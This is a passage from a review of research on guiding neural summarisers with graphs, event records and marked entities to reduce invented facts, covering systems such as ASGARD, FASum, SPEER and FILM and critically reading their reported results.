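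ASGARD's second stage of training rewards summaries for getting relations right. A program removes words from a fact in the reference summary to make a multiple-choice question. If the reference reports that the Federal Reserve increases interest rates, the question is "___ increases ___", and the wrong answers include the same pair in reverse order. A separate model answers from the generated summary alone, and the reward rises with the probability it assigns to the correct answer. This penalises summaries that swap the roles. But the questions come from the reference, so a summary can earn the reward by stating a fact that is in the reference but missing from the article.

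Three judges checked summaries of 100 New York Times articles for three types of error. "Out of context" means that a fact lacks necessary context or appears in the wrong one, and "deletion or substitution" means that the summary wrongly drops or replaces a subject, object or clause. The figures are the percentage of summaries in which at least two judges found the error:

| | Hallucination | Out of context | Deletion or substitution |
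|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written summaries | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| Same system without the graph | 9% | 26% | 22% |
| ASGARD | 23% | 14% | 9% |
| BART | 16% | 15% | 12% |

ASGARD made far fewer errors of context and substitution than the system without the graph, but more than twice as many hallucinations. All three differences were statistically significant. The paper's abstract reports only that the summaries contained fewer unfaithful errors, which is true of two of the three types.

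We can't tell from the comparison whether the graph caused the extra hallucinations, because the system without it was also trained without the question-answering reward. The reward is a plausible cause, since it encourages the model to imitate reference summaries, which often contain outside facts. Huang and colleagues found that their writers drew on general knowledge, for example placing events in Massachusetts when the article mentioned only Boston. The judges did not separate such harmless additions from fabrications, so some of the hallucinations counted in ASGARD's 23% may be true. BART, which had no graph, hallucinated less than ASGARD and made only slightly more errors of the other two types. Its pretraining seems to have provided much of what the graph was meant to add.

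Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, ran a cleaner test of the graph itself. Their system, FASum, also lets the decoder attend to a graph of extracted triples, and they compared it with the same system without the graph. They also included UniLM, a pretrained model that has no graph:

| | Without the graph | FASum | UniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
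| FactCC score, CNN/DailyMail | 85.0 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| FactCC score, XSum | 80.6 | 81.5 | 83.2 |
| Human rating for consistency (1 to 3), CNN/DailyMail | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.65 |
| ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | 41.0 | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| ROUGE-1, XSum | 31.4 | 30.3 | 42.1 |

The graph helped on both datasets, but by less than one point on XSum, where invented facts are most common. UniLM, which uses no graph, was more consistent there. The human ratings came from three crowdworkers for each of 100 articles, and their agreement was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

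One of the paper's examples shows the kind of error a graph can prevent. An article mentioned that Gareth Bale had scored twice in a match and that Cristiano Ronaldo had scored five goals against Granada. The version without the graph credited Bale with the five goals. FASum credited each player with the correct number.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the share of each summary's triples that matched triples extracted from the article. The graph raised this share from 32% to 46%, by far the largest gain in the study. However, the same program extracted the triples that guide FASum, so the measure favours a system that repeats their wording. The measure correlated with the human ratings at 0.43, whereas *FEQA* had found almost no correlation for a similar measure.

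The same paper also describes correcting wrong relations after the summary is written. Zhu and colleagues took reference summaries, replaced names with others of the same type from the article, and trained a model to restore the originals. In a summary that wrongly had Valerie Braham dying in the 2015 Paris attacks, the corrector replaced her name with that of her husband, Philippe, the actual victim. Raters compared the original and corrected versions of 100 summaries that the corrector had changed, all from an older system, BottomUp. The corrected version was more accurate in 42% of their judgements and less accurate in 15%. The corrector raised the FactCC score of FASum's own summaries by only 0.3 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.2 on XSum.

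### Events as a way of choosing content

Much of the work on event guidance aims to control what a summary covers rather than to prevent invented facts. *Unsupervised Multi-Granularity Summarization* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces GranuSum, a single system for producing short, medium and detailed summaries of the same news. GranuSum treats an event as a short phrase built around a verb, such as "earthquake damages buildings". It finds these phrases with 76 grammatical patterns and does not assign event types or roles.

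GranuSum learns without reference summaries. A program removes a few sentences from a document and extracts their events, and the model learns to rebuild the sentences from those events and the remaining text. In a short dialogue, for example, the model receives "play basketball" and the lines around the gap, and must produce "How about playing basketball?" This training teaches the model to write from events, but it has the same flaw as FROST's pretraining, since a removed sentence may contain details that the model can only guess.

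When summarising, GranuSum must decide which events matter. It writes a trial summary from all the candidate events, then removes one event and writes another. An event is important if removing it changes the summary a lot:

salience(e) = −similarity(summary without e, summary with all events)

The similarity is the sum of the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores. For example, when a sentence reports that a basketball club said Moses Malone would be remembered as an icon, removing the event "club say" barely changes the trial summary, but removing "Malone be remember" loses the main point. Giving the model more of the top-ranked events produces a more detailed summary. The ranking measures how much each event affects the model's output, not whether the source supports that output.

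*Enhancing LLM with Evolutionary Fine-Tuning for News Summary Generation* (Xiao and Chen, 2023) applies event guidance to ChatGLM, a large language model. The model first extracts several event patterns from a news article, each consisting of an event type and its roles, such as a bombing with a perpetrator, victim, target and tool. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, then improves these patterns. It favours those whose roles are frequent and closely connected to others, and creates new patterns by swapping roles between existing ones. The best pattern goes into the prompt for the summary.

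This procedure does not check that a recombined pattern still describes an event in the article. The patterns raised ROUGE-1 from 0.489 to 0.568 on a collection of news articles and headlines, and from 0.314 to 0.378 on a small collection about pests in stored grain. The paper calls the results accurate and reliable. But all its measures compare the output with the reference headline or title, so they show better relevance and do not show whether the articles supported what the model wrote.

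The same limit applies to one of the newest benchmarks. In *Query-Focused Event Summarization*, Hu and Wang (2026) collected 16,684 documents on eight major news topics, with 104 queries such as "impact on wildlife and ecosystems" for the BP oil spill. Their system retrieves the relevant documents and uses Qwen2.5-7B to extract events from them. It then groups similar events, keeps the most typical one from each group, and removes near-duplicates. The remaining events form the summary without a separate writing stage, so invented facts can only enter when Qwen extracts the events.

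Three people compared the system's output with the reference summaries for eight queries about Yemen. They matched 27% of the system's events to an event in the reference, against 12% for a rival system, FG-RAG. The system covered 42% of the reference events, and FG-RAG covered 33%. The reference summaries may omit real events, so the system's other 73% were not necessarily invented.

### Do event records make summaries more faithful?

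The most direct evidence comes from event-keyed summarisation, in which a model is given a text and a record of one event in it, and summarises that event. The first dataset for this task appeared in 2024 and reused event templates from the Message Understanding Conferences, the source of the technology behind SUMMONS. *Cross-Document Event-Keyed Summarization* (Walden, Kuchmiichuk et al., 2024) then introduced a larger dataset of 1,265 document pairs, each made up of a short Wikipedia passage and a web article it cites.

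The records use FrameNet, a catalogue of situations and the roles people and things play in them. Experts corrected the arguments in each record and wrote two summaries of the event, one based on the passage and one on both documents. For example, one passage-based summary is "Areva renewed a uranium deal with Niger in January 2008." The version based on both documents adds the exact day and an investment of more than a billion euros.

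Walden and colleagues compared several inputs: the text alone, the text with the event type and role names but no arguments, and the text with the full record. They scored the results with AlignScore. The table shows averages for four models that worked from a prompt without examples (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku) and for three fine-tuned ones (BART, PEGASUS and T5):

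| | Text only | Text, event type and role names | Text and full event record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, one document | 93.7 | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Prompted models, two documents | 78.6 | 84.5 | 88.0 |
| Fine-tuned models, one document | 97.9 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Fine-tuned models, two documents | 95.5 | 95.5 | 90.6 |

A model given only the text can summarise whatever is easiest to support, which is easier than describing a particular event. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, because the model is told which kind of event to describe in both, and they differ only in whether it also gets the arguments. Adding the arguments raised the scores of all four prompted models on both tasks, by 3.6 points on average, but lowered the average score of the fine-tuned models, especially with two documents.

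A second measure, FActScore, splits a summary into small claims and uses a language model to check each one against the source. The arguments made little difference to the prompted models' scores on average (a gain of 1.1 points with one document and 0.3 with two), and the fine-tuned models again did slightly worse. The benefit for prompted models therefore depends on the measure used. Neither measure is perfect, since even the Wikipedia passage scored slightly under 100 when compared with itself.

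Worked examples helped more than the arguments did. With the full record and one document, adding three examples to the prompt raised the prompted models' average AlignScore from 86.9 to 94.9.

The records were much better at directing the summary to the right content. For T5 with one document, ROUGE-1 rose from 58 with the text alone to 77 with the full record. Walden and colleagues also had people rate the summaries of 30 events, but every model in that test had the full record, so the ratings cannot show whether the record made the summaries more faithful.

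They also tried giving the models the record without the text. With one document, the average AlignScore fell to 69 for the prompted models and 58 for the fine-tuned ones. Unlike SUMMONS, a neural model that turns a few role names and phrases into a sentence can add connections that the record doesn't state.

### When the event record is wrong

In these experiments, experts had corrected the event records. A working system would have to depend on an extraction program, so Walden and colleagues tested what happens when the records contain errors. For each role in a record, they introduced an error with probability *p*, choosing at random whether to add a wrong argument, delete an argument, or replace one with something wrong. GPT-4o made the edits, taking the wrong arguments from the text. At *p* = 0.5, about half of all roles contained an error.

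Three models then wrote summaries from the damaged records and the undamaged text. T5 had learned from correct records and had no warning. The prompts for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini warned that the record might contain errors and told the model to correct them from the text. They also included examples of damaged records paired with correct summaries. These are the AlignScore results:

| | *p* = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
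|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, one document | 98.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, one document | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini, one document | 94.1 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| T5, two documents | 92.5 | 92.0 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, two documents | 91.0 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini, two documents | 88.5 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 80.9 |

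With one document, the errors had almost no effect on whether the text supported the summary, but they changed what the summary was about. Between *p* = 0 and *p* = 0.5, ROUGE-1 fell by 7 to 9 points for all three models, and the summaries contained fewer of the arguments in the reference. The passages were only about two sentences long, so a model could easily check the record against them or write about something else that the passage supported.

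With two documents, T5's score fell by about five points, which suggests that some of the errors did reach its summaries. The other two models' scores dropped sharply at *p* = 0.1, when only a tenth of the roles had been edited, then partly recovered as the records got worse. If the wrong arguments were causing the drop, it should have grown with *p*. The prompt is a more likely cause, because it included the warning and damaged examples only from *p* = 0.1 onwards. Walden and colleagues did not test the new prompt with undamaged records, which would have separated the two effects.

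FActScore fell much less. At *p* = 0.5, it was about two points lower for T5 on both tasks and within about a point of its starting value for the other two models. The researchers also read some of the summaries and often found little loss of quality. They suggest that a model can use an imperfect record to find the relevant passage, then take the details from the passage. In one example, about plant material building up in a bog, GPT-4o Mini's summary was nearly the same at every level of damage to the record.

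Real extraction errors may do more harm than this test suggests. Every wrong argument came from the text, so the test covers real names in the wrong roles but not names that an extraction program invents. The edits were also random, whereas a program tends to fail on the same difficult sentences that a summariser would misread. There is also not always one correct record. When the researchers' annotators practised on the same ten items, the arguments in their summaries matched exactly only about 75% of the time with one document and 50% with two.

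## Does guidance still help large language models?

Guidance has reduced unsupported content in the output of small language models fine-tuned for one kind of summary. Results are mixed for larger, prompted models, and in several tests a plain request for a summary worked at least as well as a plan.

Newer models still invent facts. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, runs a public leaderboard that scores language models on summarising. The version it launched in late 2025 uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, sport and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara prompts each model to use only the information in the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary within a fifth of the passage's length. Its own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

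Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, at 3.3% of summaries. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher for longer texts and for difficult ones, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. These models all date from 2025, so their successors may have different rates.

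Hallucination rates from a different judge fall in a similar range. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Its judge, developed by Tamber and colleagues, uses human-annotated summaries of the same article to assess each new summary.

A model that hallucinates in 10% of its summaries may still get nearly every claim right. If each of *n* claims has a probability *p* of being correct, and the errors are independent, the whole text is correct with probability pⁿ. A summary with 20 claims, each 99.5% likely to be supported, has a 0.995²⁰ ≈ 90% chance of having no errors. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Toward Epistemic Stability* to explain why long outputs go wrong, but warn that a language model's errors tend to cluster, so the formula is only a rough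 guide.

Low rates of invented facts also make guidance hard to test. If 10% of unguided summaries contained invented facts, a sample of 50 would include about five of them. A method that halved the rate would leave two or three, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

Prompted models also avoid one of the faults that guidance was supposed to fix, because they have no poor reference summaries to imitate. Much of the improvement in the FROST experiments came from cleaner training data and from deleting names that the model had learned to add by training on such summaries.

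### Prompts that ask for entities

Wang, Zhang and Wang introduced summary chain-of-thought in 2023. The model first answers a list of questions about the entities and events in a text, then writes a summary using the answers. For the warehouse fire, the answers might be that police arrested Dana Whitlock and that the building failed an inspection in March.

In chain of density, introduced in the same year by Griffin Adams and others, the model writes a sparse summary, then rewrites it several times, adding more entities each time. A first draft might say that a warehouse fire killed two guards, and a later one might add Marlow Bay, Tuesday night and Dana Whitlock.

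*SPEER* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2024) describes summary chain-of-thought as producing more coherent and comprehensive summaries, and chain of density as producing denser ones, which people often preferred to the earlier drafts. Neither method was mainly a guard against invented facts, and readers' preferences are weak evidence of faithfulness. A denser summary also contains more details that could be wrong, although every added detail might come straight from the source.

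Du and colleagues later tested summary chain-of-thought for faithfulness, using US government reports and the meeting transcripts in a dataset called QMSum. They compared it with a direct request for a summary, and scored the results with FActScore, which checks individual claims, and SummaC, which is based on entailment:

| | FActScore, direct | FActScore, with questions | SummaC, direct | SummaC, with questions |
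|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 | 86.3 | 53.5 | 50.5 |
| Reports, Qwen3 8B | 90.0 | 90.1 | 48.0 | 43.9 |
| Reports, Qwen3 32B | 90.3 | 90.0 | 48.1 | 43.5 |
| Meetings, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 81.8 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| Meetings, Qwen3 8B | 81.6 | 84.8 | 37.9 | 39.8 |
| Meetings, Qwen3 32B | 80.0 | 80.4 | 37.0 | 37.4 |

The questions helped Llama a lot on FActScore, but Llama had the most room for improvement. The gain almost disappeared with the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. On the reports, SummaC scores fell for all three models.

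Du and colleagues also read 20 examples from each dataset. The question-based summaries of meetings had a clear structure, covering who attended, what they discussed and what they decided. But they often left out technical details, the reasons for decisions and who had said what. On the reports, the two Qwen models wrote summaries that were 38% and 28% shorter when they answered questions first.

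More recent work uses this kind of prompting specifically to reduce invented facts. *NTS-CoT* (2026) applies it to timelines that combine many news articles, and argues that earlier chain-of-thought methods rarely considered the difficulties of using multiple documents. It also describes these techniques as proven to work for summarisation, though the results above are less favourable.

### Marking entities in hospital notes

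*SPEER* reports the most detailed test of entity guidance in language models. The models write the account that a clinician normally writes when a patient leaves hospital, explaining what happened during the stay and why. They work from all the notes from that stay, which average about 11,000 tokens at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, where most of the study took place. Clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, so the same condition may appear many times and under several names.

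The method first finds medical entities in the notes and sorts them into problems, treatments and tests. It then groups those with the same meaning. The model SapBERT turns each mention into a vector, and the program links two mentions if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.75. Adams and colleagues chose this threshold by labelling 1,000 pairs of mentions by hand. Mentions connected through a chain of links form one group, so "Diabetes type 2", "DM II" and "DM2" count as a single concept. An average patient's notes contain 1,666 mentions in 473 groups.

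Only 5.7% of these groups appear in the clinician's summary, and a small classifier has to find them. It reads the notes, averages the vectors for all the mentions in a group, and adds information about how often the group occurs. Another layer compares the groups with one another, and the classifier estimates whether each one belongs in the summary. The classifier has 279 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the models that write the summaries, but it was better at choosing entities than those models were.

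Next, a program puts double curly brackets around every mention of a chosen concept in the notes. Before writing each sentence, the language model lists the marked mentions it is about to use. One of the paper's sample notes says that a 90-year-old patient has "HTN" (hypertension), and another that the patient is stable for discharge on "ACE" (a type of blood-pressure drug). With those two terms marked, the output might be:

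> Entities 1: HTN. Sentence 1: The patient is a 90-year-old with hypertension. Entities 2: ACE. Sentence 2: The patient was stable and went home on an ACE inhibitor.

The program deletes the lists afterwards and keeps the sentences. The lists direct the model to a particular place in the notes. They also record what the model has already covered, which matters because some summaries include more than 100 concepts. FROST could also plan one sentence at a time, but it selected the entities itself, while in SPEER the classifier selects them.

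Adams and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β, on about 167,000 admissions to the Columbia hospital between 2020 and 2023. They compared *SPEER* with the same models without guidance and with versions that received the chosen concepts as a list after the notes. The concepts came from the clinician's summary during training and from the classifier in the tests.

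There were three test sets: 1,000 more admissions from the same period, 1,000 from 2010 to 2014, when the hospital used a different records system, and 900 from MIMIC-III, a public collection from another institution. The two main measures were:

hallucination rate = entity mentions in the summary with no synonym in the notes / all entity mentions in the summary

coverage = concepts found in the notes, the clinician's summary and the generated summary / concepts found in the notes and the clinician's summary

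They also used ClinDistill, a classifier that scores the faithfulness of each sentence, with an average of around zero and higher scores for more faithful ones. These are the averages for the three test sets:

| | Hallucination rate | Coverage | ClinDistill | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no guidance | 12.6% | 33.9% | 0.886 | 197 |
| Mistral, list after the notes | 15.1% | 40.1% | 0.683 | 251 |
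| Mistral, *SPEER* | 7.8% | 43.0% | 0.947 | 234 |
| Zephyr, no guidance | 13.8% | 38.6% | 0.789 | 257 |
| Zephyr, list after the notes | 13.2% | 41.5% | 0.633 | 267 |
| Zephyr, *SPEER* | 8.4% | 43.9% | 0.907 | 267 |

*SPEER* reduced the hallucination rate by almost two-fifths for both models while covering more of what the clinicians had included. (Zephyr's rate without guidance is 13.2% in the paper's text but 13.8% in its results table.) Mistral improved most on MIMIC-III, where its rate fell from 11.6% to 4.0%. Adams and colleagues suggest that looking for marked words transfers more easily to an unfamiliar hospital than judging what matters does.

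The improvement was slightly less consistent than the paper suggests. On the admissions from 2010 to 2014, Mistral's ClinDistill score fell from 1.02 without guidance to 0.872 with *SPEER*, although its hallucination rate improved from 9.9% to 7.5%.

### Why a list can do harm

The list improved coverage for both models but did not reliably prevent invented entities. The paper reports that models with a list hallucinated more across all the test sets, but its results table shows exceptions. Mistral's rate rose from 11.6% to 17.1% on MIMIC-III and from 16.1% to 19.3% on the recent Columbia admissions, but fell slightly on the older ones. Zephyr's rate fell from 17.6% to 15.2% on the recent admissions. The average ClinDistill score dropped sharply for both models, which is stronger evidence against the list.

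Adams and colleagues suspect that the models learned to rely on the list, which may be "stealing attention away from the source notes". Every concept on a training list belonged in the summary, but most of the content in the notes did not. A model could therefore do well in training by including each listed concept and adding plausible details not drawn from the notes.

They tested this indirectly by changing one part of the method at a time, using Zephyr and the recent Columbia admissions:

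| | Hallucination rate | Coverage | ClinDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 17.6% | 51.6% | 0.570 |
| List after the notes | 15.2% | 58.2% | 0.554 |
| Marks in the notes instead | 14.7% | 57.4% | 0.673 |
| Marks, and entities listed before each sentence (*SPEER*) | 12.2% | 58.8% | 0.666 |

Replacing the list with marks hardly changed the hallucination rate but raised the ClinDistill score considerably. This fits the explanation, because the model received the same concepts in both versions but had to find the marked ones in the notes. Listing entities before each sentence then reduced the hallucination rate by another 2.5 points and left ClinDistill about the same.

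But the study did not measure the models' attention, and the comparison used only Zephyr, for which the list had done less harm. Length might also have contributed, since the list made Mistral's summaries 27% longer. In a related study, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) found that error rates rose with length. But length can't be the main explanation, because *SPEER* summaries were nearly as long as the ones written from a list and had about half as many unsupported entities.

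*SPEER* also made the models follow their guidance more closely. Zephyr's summaries included 68% of the chosen concepts with *SPEER*, 62% with a list, and 58% with marks but no sentence plans. But about a quarter of the concepts from the notes that appeared in its *SPEER* summaries were not ones the classifier had chosen. The brackets and lists encourage a model to use certain entities but do not prevent it from using others.

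### What the hospital results leave open

Like entity precision, the hallucination rate in this study does not show whether the summary uses a concept correctly. Synonym matching makes the check even more lenient. The program groups "leukocytosis", a high white blood cell count, with "WBC count", the test that measures it. A summary that invented leukocytosis for a patient with a normal count could therefore pass.

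The three entity types also leave out details that matter to patients. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (Das, Ahmed and Sakib, 2025) includes a hospital report that suggests increasing a patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving a dose. A language model's version for the patient recommended an increase "to 1000 mg". *SPEER*'s measure would match metformin to the report but would not flag the added dose.

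In another of their examples, the report contained the phrase "year old male" without an age, and Qwen2.5 described the patient as 45 years old. It filled the gap much as the summariser of the warehouse story did after "Mayor".

The *SPEER* paper and its appendices report no human evaluation, which is a serious gap. In earlier work by Adams, clinical experts annotated machine-written hospital summaries and found wrong claims and critical omissions that existing automatic measures missed. ClinDistill was developed in response, and learned from a combination of those measures chosen to reduce the reward for copying. It improves on them but cannot replace a clinician's review.

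Training is another reason the results may not apply to prompted models. Mistral and Zephyr were fine-tuned on reference summaries here, as BART and PEGASUS were. In one set of hospital summaries that Adams studied, an average of 40% of the entities in the references had no match in the notes. *SPEER* may work partly by counteracting a tendency to add unsupported entities that models learn from references like these. A model that had never been fine-tuned on them might gain less.

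### Extracting first with stronger models

Studies of larger models usually extract sentences or facts rather than entities. Du and colleagues tested a two-step method in which the model first picks out important sentences and then writes from them. This raised FActScore on meetings for all three models: from 71.6 to 76.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 81.6 to 86.3 for Qwen3 8B and from 80.0 to 83.4 for Qwen3 32B. Unlike the gain from answering questions, this gain did not disappear with the largest model, but SummaC scores barely changed.

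The government reports show the opposite pattern, with the larger gains on SummaC. Du and colleagues also tried choosing the sentences with LexRank, an algorithm from 2004 that favours sentences similar to many others in the document. This produced most of the improvement in SummaC, raising it by 8 to 11 points, but FActScore fell for every model. Summaries written from extracted sentences may score higher on SummaC because they resemble the source more closely, even if their individual claims are no more accurate.

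In Yuan and Zhang's human ratings of five systems, GPT-5 with a plain prompt scored highest for faithfulness, at 4.42 out of 5, and GPT-4.1 with extract-then-write scored lowest, 0.44 points behind. Their results also show the danger of relying on a language model to judge summaries. G-Eval, a GPT-based measure, gave all five systems between 4.96 and 4.99 and ranked extract-then-write slightly ahead of GPT-5.

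Splitting up a document can also separate a fact from its conditions. One tested method had GPT-4.1 summarise a document in sections and then combine the results. The instructions for cutting vegetables recommended pieces two to three inches long for cooking, but allowed longer ones for eating raw. The combined summary gave two to three inches for both. That measurement was in the source, so a check of entities and numbers would miss the error.

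GPT-5 did not become more faithful when it reasoned more before answering, although its success might suggest that models now do their own planning. When Yuan and Zhang increased its reasoning setting on three datasets, its AlignScore fell steadily and its SummaC score fell more gently. They suggest that the model "over-thinks" the source and begins to fill in gaps. On Vectara's leaderboard, too, several reasoning models did worse than the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

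A second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave less clear results. On scientific papers, AlignScore rose from 0.88 with no reasoning to 0.98 with a small reasoning allowance, then fell to 0.75 with a larger one. SummaC was highest with the larger allowance. The tests used only 100 documents from each dataset, and the best setting differs between the two measures, so the results show only that additional reasoning does not reliably improve factual consistency.

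Separating extraction from writing can also make the output worse when the writing step has no access to the original input. Freeman and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on an industrial writing task rather than summarisation. The model first extracted facts, then wrote from those facts instead of the original prompt. A judge preferred the result to a direct answer in only 34 of 100 runs. They attribute much of the difficulty to the extraction, since the writing step can use only the extracted facts.

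A revised version won 8 of 10 runs, so the initial failure was not inherent in the two-step design. However, all the runs used one prompt, and GPT-5 was also the judge. It compared the answers' overall quality, so neither result measures how many facts the model invented.

Some newer systems check the summary after writing it. *AgenticSum* (2026) revises summaries of clinical notes. To evaluate it, people compared each first draft with its revision to see which contained more unsupported content. Every first draft already contained some. This is a reasonable test of whether revision removes errors, but it can't show how often revision would add an error to a draft that had none.

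None of these tests on larger models repeats the comparison in *SPEER*. Yuan and Zhang extracted whole sentences, Du and colleagues used questions or sentences, and Walden and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet event records that came from experts. To repeat the comparison properly, researchers would give a current model the same hospital notes with no guidance, with a list of entities, or with the entities marked, and have clinicians check the summaries.

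The outcome is hard to predict. *SPEER*'s language models could read only 8,192 tokens, so a program first removed the sections of the notes that seemed least relevant. The average MIMIC-III record has about 44,000 tokens, more than four-fifths of which had to be removed. GPT-4.1 can read a million tokens and would not need that filter. With far more text to read, it could miss important details more easily, which might make the marks more useful, but it may also be much better at finding those details without them.

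## What if a good summary needs facts that the source does not contain?

A rule that allows only names from the source also deletes true and useful names that the source doesn't contain. In the warehouse story, it would delete both Peter Harris and Ruth Adeyemi, even though Adeyemi really is the mayor. Nan and colleagues' training-data filter and FROST's drop-prompt both apply this kind of rule.

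Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, object that such methods discard background that readers need. In one of their examples, a BBC article about asylum seekers mentions only "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, and a reader who does not follow European politics would want them.

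To find out how common this is, they labelled every entity in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. If the article did not support an entity, they looked for it on Wikipedia and Google:

| | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Not supported by the article, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not supported by the article, and false or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
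| Taken from the article, but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

The second row contains what the paper calls factual hallucinations. The paper reports that more than half of all hallucinated entities are factual, but this is true only if the 55 misused ones are left out (441 of 862 is 51%, and 441 of 917 is 48%). Some of the 421 entities counted as false may also be true, since the annotators put an entity in that group if they found nothing about it online. Deleting every entity that the article does not support would therefore remove about one true entity for each false one.

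Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations on the same dataset were false. They tested older models and judged whether whole summaries were true rather than checking single names, which may explain much of the difference.

### Separating true additions from false ones

A summariser could keep the true additions if a program could recognise them. The classifier that Cao and colleagues built for this blanks out an entity in a finished summary and asks two models how likely that entity is to fill the gap. One model sees only the rest of the summary, *c*. The other also reads the source, *S*. For an entity *e*, this gives:

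prior = p(e|c)

posterior = p(e|c, S)

The first model is ordinary BART, and the second is a BART model trained to fill such gaps in reference summaries, using the article as additional input.

A name that the article supports usually has a high posterior. An invented one, such as Peter Harris, tends to have a low prior and a low posterior, because nothing in the article suggests it. "Jean-Claude" can have a high posterior without appearing in the article, if the second model has learned from other stories that he is the Juncker who talks to MEPs about migration. The classifier uses the two probabilities and whether the entity occurs in the article to find the 20 most similar entities in the hand-labelled set, then classifies the entity based on their labels.

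The classifier was right about whether an entity was factual 91% of the time, compared with 81% for looking the name up in the article. But about 85% of the labelled entities were factual, so a program that approved everything would have done nearly as well. A three-way test, in which the classifier also had to judge whether the article supported the entity, was more informative. It caught only 56% of the false additions, and 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions were correctly labelled.

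Much of the knowledge behind the true additions seems to come from XSum itself. When Cao and colleagues trained the second model on CNN/DailyMail instead, it gave many of these entities a very low probability. The entities whose probabilities differed most between the two versions appeared about three times as often in similar XSum articles as in similar CNN/DailyMail ones. A summariser can therefore name a politician whom the BBC often writes about, but it would have had little chance to learn who runs Marlow Bay.

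They also used the classifier to set rewards when training a summariser. The reward for each token of a reference summary is normally the probability that an ordinary summariser assigns to it, but tokens in an entity that the classifier labels non-factual receive a penalty instead. Since journalists wrote the references, many of the penalised names must be correct. The penalty probably trains the model not to generate names that it has no basis for predicting, such as Ruth Adeyemi's.

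| | Ordinary training | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities not found in the article | 42.0% | 37.2% | 32.8% |
| Entities the classifier considers factual | 82.8% | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| Entities it considers true additions | 21.4% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| *FEQA* score | 25.9 | 26.5 | 27.3 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.1 | 44.6 | 43.0 |

With the smaller penalty, the summaries had fewer outside entities in total but more outside entities that the classifier judged to be true. This is the desired result, but the same classifier supplied both the reward and the score. The gain on *FEQA*, which is independent of the classifier, was much smaller.

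### Looking the fact up

Another option is to give the model the missing facts instead of relying on what it learned in training. *Faithful to the Document or to the World?* (Dong, Wieting and Verga, 2022) takes them from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. One article reported a fire at a firm called Plasgran in the village of Wimblington. The summariser, T5, placed the fire in Oxfordshire. Wikidata links Wimblington to Cambridgeshire, and the system corrected the county.

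About 60% of the places in XSum's reference summaries are missing from the articles. Just under a third of those are one link away in Wikidata from something the article mentions. Following a second link found almost no more of the missing places, but it raised the number of candidate facts for an average article from 790 to 5,365.

Adding the facts to the input article helped little. Facts about places raised the FactCC score from 23.71 to 24.15, but randomly chosen facts raised it to 24.11.

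Dong and colleagues had more success with revising a finished summary. A program blanks out the entities, and a second model, FILM, fills the gaps with the help of a large memory of facts. Each fact is stored under its subject and relation, such as (Wimblington, historic county), with the answer attached. FILM finds the entries that best fit the gap and uses their answers to choose an entity. The table shows how often the entities matched those in the reference:

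| | Not in the article, before | Not in the article, after | In the article, before | In the article, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68.7% | 73.4% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| People | 80.0% | 76.1% | 79.8% | 72.6% |
| Organisations | 66.8% | 50.1% | 74.0% | 55.5% |

Revision improved results for places but worsened them for people and organisations. Wikidata covers places better, and facts about them seldom change. People's roles change more often. When the study was done, Wikidata listed Joe Biden as the US president, which was wrong for the older articles in the dataset.

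Annotators also compared entities before and after revision, and could use search engines to check them. In 288 judgements, they preferred the revised entity 26.7% of the time and the original 22.3%. The paper calls this difference significant, but it amounts to about 77 preferences against 64, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven roughly three times in ten. Both entities were wrong in 31.3% of the judgements.

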